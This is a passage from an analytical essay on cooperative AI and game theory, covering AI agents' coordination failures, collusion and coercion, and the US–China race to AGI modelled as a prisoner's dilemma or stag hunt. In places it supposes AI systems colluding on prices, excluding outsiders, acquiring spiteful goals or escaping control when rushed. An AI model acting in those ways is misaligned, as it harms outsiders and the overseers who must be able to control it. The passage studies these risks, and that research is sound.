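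Trivedi and colleagues reject this comparison because even a single dominant system would have to deal with people, institutions and other software that adapt to it, so its designers can't avoid the problem by building only one. They add that if the system's alignment were subtly wrong, there would be no rival to limit the damage. Clifton grants that one dominant actor would probably mean less conflict, at least once it was dominant, but doubts that the analysis is so simple.

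These replies show that alignment isn't enough, but not that cooperation deserves equal effort. A misaligned system could be fatal even with excellent treaties, so someone who thinks misalignment is likely will still put alignment first. The two problems are connected, though, because a company or state that fears falling behind has less time for safety. An agreement to slow down could give alignment researchers the time they need.

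### Whether capable agents will cooperate anyway

Highly capable agents may still need somebody to supply good rules, despite the objection that they will see for themselves that fighting is wasteful. Two drivers in the game of chicken can both see that a crash is wasteful and still crash, if each expects the other to swerve. Greater intelligence doesn't determine which equilibrium agents settle on, or remove the reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma that is played once. The language models in Tewolde and colleagues' tests mostly defected until they had a mechanism such as contracts.

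Trivedi and colleagues go further and argue that the usual way of building AI makes cooperation unlikely. Developers train a system on fixed data and test it on fixed benchmarks, neither of which reacts to what the system does. People, institutions and other AI systems do react. Let *θ* stand for how hard a system exploits some pattern in its training data, *J* for how well it does after release, and *π*ⱼ for the behaviour of another party *j*. The effect of exploiting the pattern a little harder is

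d*J*/d*θ* = ∂*J*/∂*θ* + Σ (∂*J*/∂*π*ⱼ) · (d*π*ⱼ/d*θ*).

The first term is the direct effect, and the sum adds the effects of everyone else's reactions. Suppose each phantom booking raises a user's chance of getting a table by 3 percentage points if restaurants don't react, but their reaction lowers it by 5. The old data show only the gain of 3, so more training on them would make the agent place more phantom bookings, even though each one lowers its user's chance by 2 points overall. Trivedi and colleagues call this property "self-undermining".

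They prove that training in isolation fails when other parties' reactions are harmful and strong enough. Those conditions don't hold in a stag hunt, where an agent that reliably hunts the stag gives others a reason to join it, so their reactions help. The proof therefore shows that training in isolation can fail, but not that it usually will. Developers can also train agents alongside others that learn, as several methods for repeated games already do. Trivedi and colleagues want tests in which the other parties adapt to the system, and report that no existing test meets all their requirements.

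Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligent system could predict how everyone would react, because no data exist on a world that contains the new system, people change their behaviour when they know that something is predicting it, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but a system doesn't need perfect forecasts to predict that a war would be harmful. They also argue that even if a system could predict the best arrangement, people who had no chance to challenge it might consider it illegitimate and refuse to go along, and an arrangement that depends on their cooperation would then fail.

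Markets might also weed out agents that don't cooperate, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with identifiable partners, a way to punish cheats, and enough time for selection to work before the damage builds up. An owner can retrain an AI agent overnight or run it through a shell company, so a bad reputation may not last. Tewolde and colleagues' simulations support this argument, since selection helped cooperation only where a mechanism was in place.

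Sceptics can fairly point out that no coordination failure among AI systems has yet caused a catastrophe. Trivedi and colleagues answer that automated trading and pricing have already done harm on a smaller scale, and that by the time the evidence is undeniable, people may depend too heavily on the technology to change it easily. The second argument would justify precautions against almost any new technology, so it adds little unless we have separate reason to think the danger is real.

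### Collusion, exclusion and coercion

Cooperation can be good for those who take part and bad for everyone else. Collusion is one example, as when pricing software keeps petrol expensive. Agents could also exclude outsiders, for instance by offering good terms only to agents from the same developer. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (Dafoe et al., 2020) discusses how cooperation can harm outsiders, along with the worry that research on cooperation will improve the skills needed for coercion.

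Understanding and commitment, two of the abilities that cooperative AI sets out to improve, also help with coercion. A blackmailer needs to understand what the victim fears and to make a credible commitment to carry out the threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that some coercive capabilities are also essential for cooperation in its description of a grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University who is developing ways to measure such capabilities in AI systems.

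Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless take as a working hypothesis that broad gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. One argument for this is that people and organisations nearly always have some interests in common, as players do in most of the 144 simple games, so better skills should create more chances for mutual gain than for harm. But counting games doesn't measure the stakes in each, and a few very destructive conflicts or cartels could outweigh many useful deals. Two-player games also leave out third parties whom the players' agreement might hurt.

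Dafoe and colleagues also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out if everyone shares them, much as two chess players who both train harder remain evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Coercive gains leave the balance of power unchanged if both sides improve equally and at the same time, but the gap between stronger and weaker models in Anthropic's trading experiment suggests that they may not. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026), the foundation's research director, Lewis Hammond, listed "agentic inequality" among the promising research areas at the summer school in August. Equal improvement can also be dangerous. If both drivers in a game of chicken learn to throw out the steering wheel faster, neither gains an advantage and both are more likely to crash.

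Another argument is that the victims of a cartel or a bully can use the same skills to organise and resist, and usually outnumber their opponents. But small groups organise more easily than large ones, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965. Five landlords can agree on a rent more easily than 10,000 tenants can agree to refuse it. AI might narrow that gap by making it easier for large groups to coordinate, but it would make coordination easier for the landlords too.

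Because the hypothesis is uncertain, researchers have looked for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Safe Pareto improvements are one candidate, since they make a conflict less destructive without requiring either side to give way. Another approach is to build systems that enforce only some commitments. Clifton points out that laws enforce contracts but typically don't let a person arrange to be jailed for failing to carry out a threat. A platform for AI agents could likewise enforce agreements that both sides had accepted and refuse to enforce one-sided ultimatums. Telling threats from bargaining is hard, though, because the platform would have to know what each side was entitled to. For example, a supplier who demands more money before delivering is threatening a customer who has already paid, but only bargaining with one who hasn't.

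Cooperation depends on agents' motives as well as their skills. Two agents that each value the other's loss as much as their own gain are in pure conflict, so cooperative skills cannot help them. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how models acquire goals such as spite. Taylor is testing whether a model is more likely to acquire such a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour that fits the goal.

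### The race between the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most work of economic or military importance. Whether their governments could agree to slow down depends on what kind of game they are in. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, analyses this with a simple model. In the model, each country either develops AGI carefully or speeds up and neglects safety. If either speeds up, both face a greater danger of catastrophe, whichever country builds AGI first.

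Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 100 and getting it second is worth 20. If two countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of getting it first, so each has an expected payoff of 60. A country that accelerates alone gets it first 70% of the time. The table lists the American payoff first, for two estimates of how much the added danger lowers each country's payoff.

| | Added danger costs 10 | Added danger costs 25 |
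|---|---|---|
| **Both are careful** | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| **Only the United States accelerates** | 66, 34 | 51, 19 |
| **Only China accelerates** | 34, 66 | 19, 51 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50, 50 | 35, 35 |

If the danger costs 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it costs 25, a country does best to be careful when the other is careful and to accelerate when the other accelerates, as in a stag hunt. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

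(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

where *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, *x* is a careful country's chance of beating an accelerating one, and *c* is the cost of the danger. Here the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

In the stag hunt, each country needs assurance that the other will hold back. With a cost of 25, it should hold back too if it thinks the chance of that is above 64%. Inspections that raise both countries' estimates above that level could be enough, without penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence makes things worse, because a country that is sure its rival will hold back gains 6 by accelerating. There, the countries need an enforceable conditional commitment to hold back, under which a country would lose more than it gained by cheating.

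Inspections can help supply that commitment if they are fast enough. Suppose a country starts to accelerate, and inspectors might catch it before it has built a lead. If they do, its rival will accelerate too. The cheating country gets 66 if it escapes detection and 50 if it is caught, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection is above 37.5%. The rival's threat to accelerate is credible because the rival gets 50 by responding and 34 by doing nothing.

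Agreement also becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In another version of the model, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it, earning ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, mutual care in the table's prisoner's dilemma is stable if a careful country's ordinary returns are at least 0.7 higher per round than those it could earn by accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, they have to be at least 6 higher. States have signed arms-control treaties despite deep mistrust, but they could expect to deal with each other for decades, whereas a race to AGI may have only a few rounds left.

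### How dangerous the race has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model but lets the countries choose not to build superintelligence. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and both sides get 0 if neither builds. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides lose *D*. A country that builds alone therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) − *qD*. When *q* is above 1/(1 + *D*), this payoff is negative, so a country does better to hold back if its rival does.

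For the race to be a stag hunt, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 50% if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their estimates the race could well be a stag hunt.

The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear AGI think that building it amounts to using it. A state that didn't build AGI would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence works only if the risk of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in 2024. He thought that in a close race, either side could break an agreement and reach superintelligence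 so quickly that no agreement would be stable.

The post shows that Ash's threshold depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with winning, not on how bad losing is. But how bad losing is does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk is 20%, a country with the original payoff for losing should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it has to be 71% sure. A risk just past the threshold helps very little. At 11%, even with the original payoff for losing, a country would have to be 90% sure. Such a race is technically a stag hunt, but it would be almost as hard to stop as a prisoner's dilemma.

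The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises the same worry, arguing that states will race even when catastrophe is likely because certain defeat looks worse to them. In the stag hunt, this happens when each state expects the other to race. The better equilibrium is still possible, but promises alone may not be enough to reach it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could lower the stakes by showing its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten them, which would give them less reason to take extreme preventive action. If losing looked less terrible, each side would also need less assurance to hold back.

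Both models assume that a second racer adds no danger. If it does, the result may change again. Suppose that in the RAND model the danger lowers each country's payoff by 25 when one accelerates and by 45 when both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets 19 by staying careful and 15 by accelerating too. Staying careful is best whatever the other country does, so the two don't need a treaty if both see the risk accurately.

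### Mutual restraint and its critics

In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Restraint is not rational in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so their argument requires either a large shared danger or some way to make cheating unprofitable. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release such systems. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues more cautiously that a pause can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

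Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries estimate the danger alike, which is a weak point. If the United States puts the cost at 25 and China puts it at 10, China will accelerate whatever the United States does, and the United States, if it knows this, will accelerate too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent restraint. A leader's private hopes could also prevent it. One reader discussing the philosophy teacher's post pointed out that people who expect superintelligence to extend their own lives may value winning far more than the model allows.

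Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published in July. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in areas such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most current AI products depend on. Good inspections would largely answer the first objection, which applies to agreements that nobody can verify. The second is harder to answer because, even if both countries want a deal, China might want limits that let it catch up and the United States might want limits that keep it ahead.

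Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from that disagreement. He argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. In the RAND model's terms, a credible threat would reduce what China could gain by refusing. But the threat could fail, as threats can in the game of chicken, if China committed first to ignoring it.

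Other models give more pessimistic results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that both countries would do best by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. In this model, the prospect of a decisive new weapon, the possibility of a first strike and even repetition make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up and threaten everyone. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way, so these models disagree mostly about how large the shared danger is, which none of them can measure.

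The countries may also be playing more than one game. Babic and Wong (Fortune, 2026) compare their competition to a stag hunt in which part of the reward is avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating, or using AI recklessly in a conflict. Rivals can share an interest in avoiding these mistakes while they continue to race.

So far, the two governments have taken steps that suit a stag hunt. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though the United States had tightened its limits on advanced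 chip exports just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with this sort of contact. Technical experts would regularly share research on the risks, without bargaining, and would discuss red lines only after they had built some trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Which approach is better depends on the game. Talks between experts could be enough if both governments already fear the race more than they want to win it. A government that doesn't could attend every meeting and still accelerate.

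### What AI could add to an agreement

AI might help most by giving both governments better evidence of the danger. If experiments that both sides could repeat showed that rushed systems escape control, a sceptical government might conclude that racing is more dangerous than it had thought, and a prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt. But experiments showing that the danger is small would remove a reason for restraint.

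Verification is the other obvious use. An AI inspector could in principle read a company's training records, compare them with the agreed limits, and report only whether the company had complied. Governments might accept this where they would refuse human inspectors, who could take secrets home. But neither AI nor human inspectors can report on a data centre they haven't been told about. Each side would also want proof that the other hadn't secretly swapped the inspector for a different program, the same problem Duclaux and colleagues identified for published code.

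An AI mediator could also suggest terms, such as limits that tighten for both countries as their systems improve. It couldn't settle whether China should be allowed to catch up, since that is a conflict over who gets what. It also couldn't punish a government that broke the agreement. Because there is no higher authority to enforce it, the main penalty is that the other side starts racing again.

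States could hand that decision to software, which would make the penalty more credible, but a false alarm could then restart the race. If a monitoring system had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 40%. Officials could check every alarm before responding, but the delay would give a real cheat time to get ahead.
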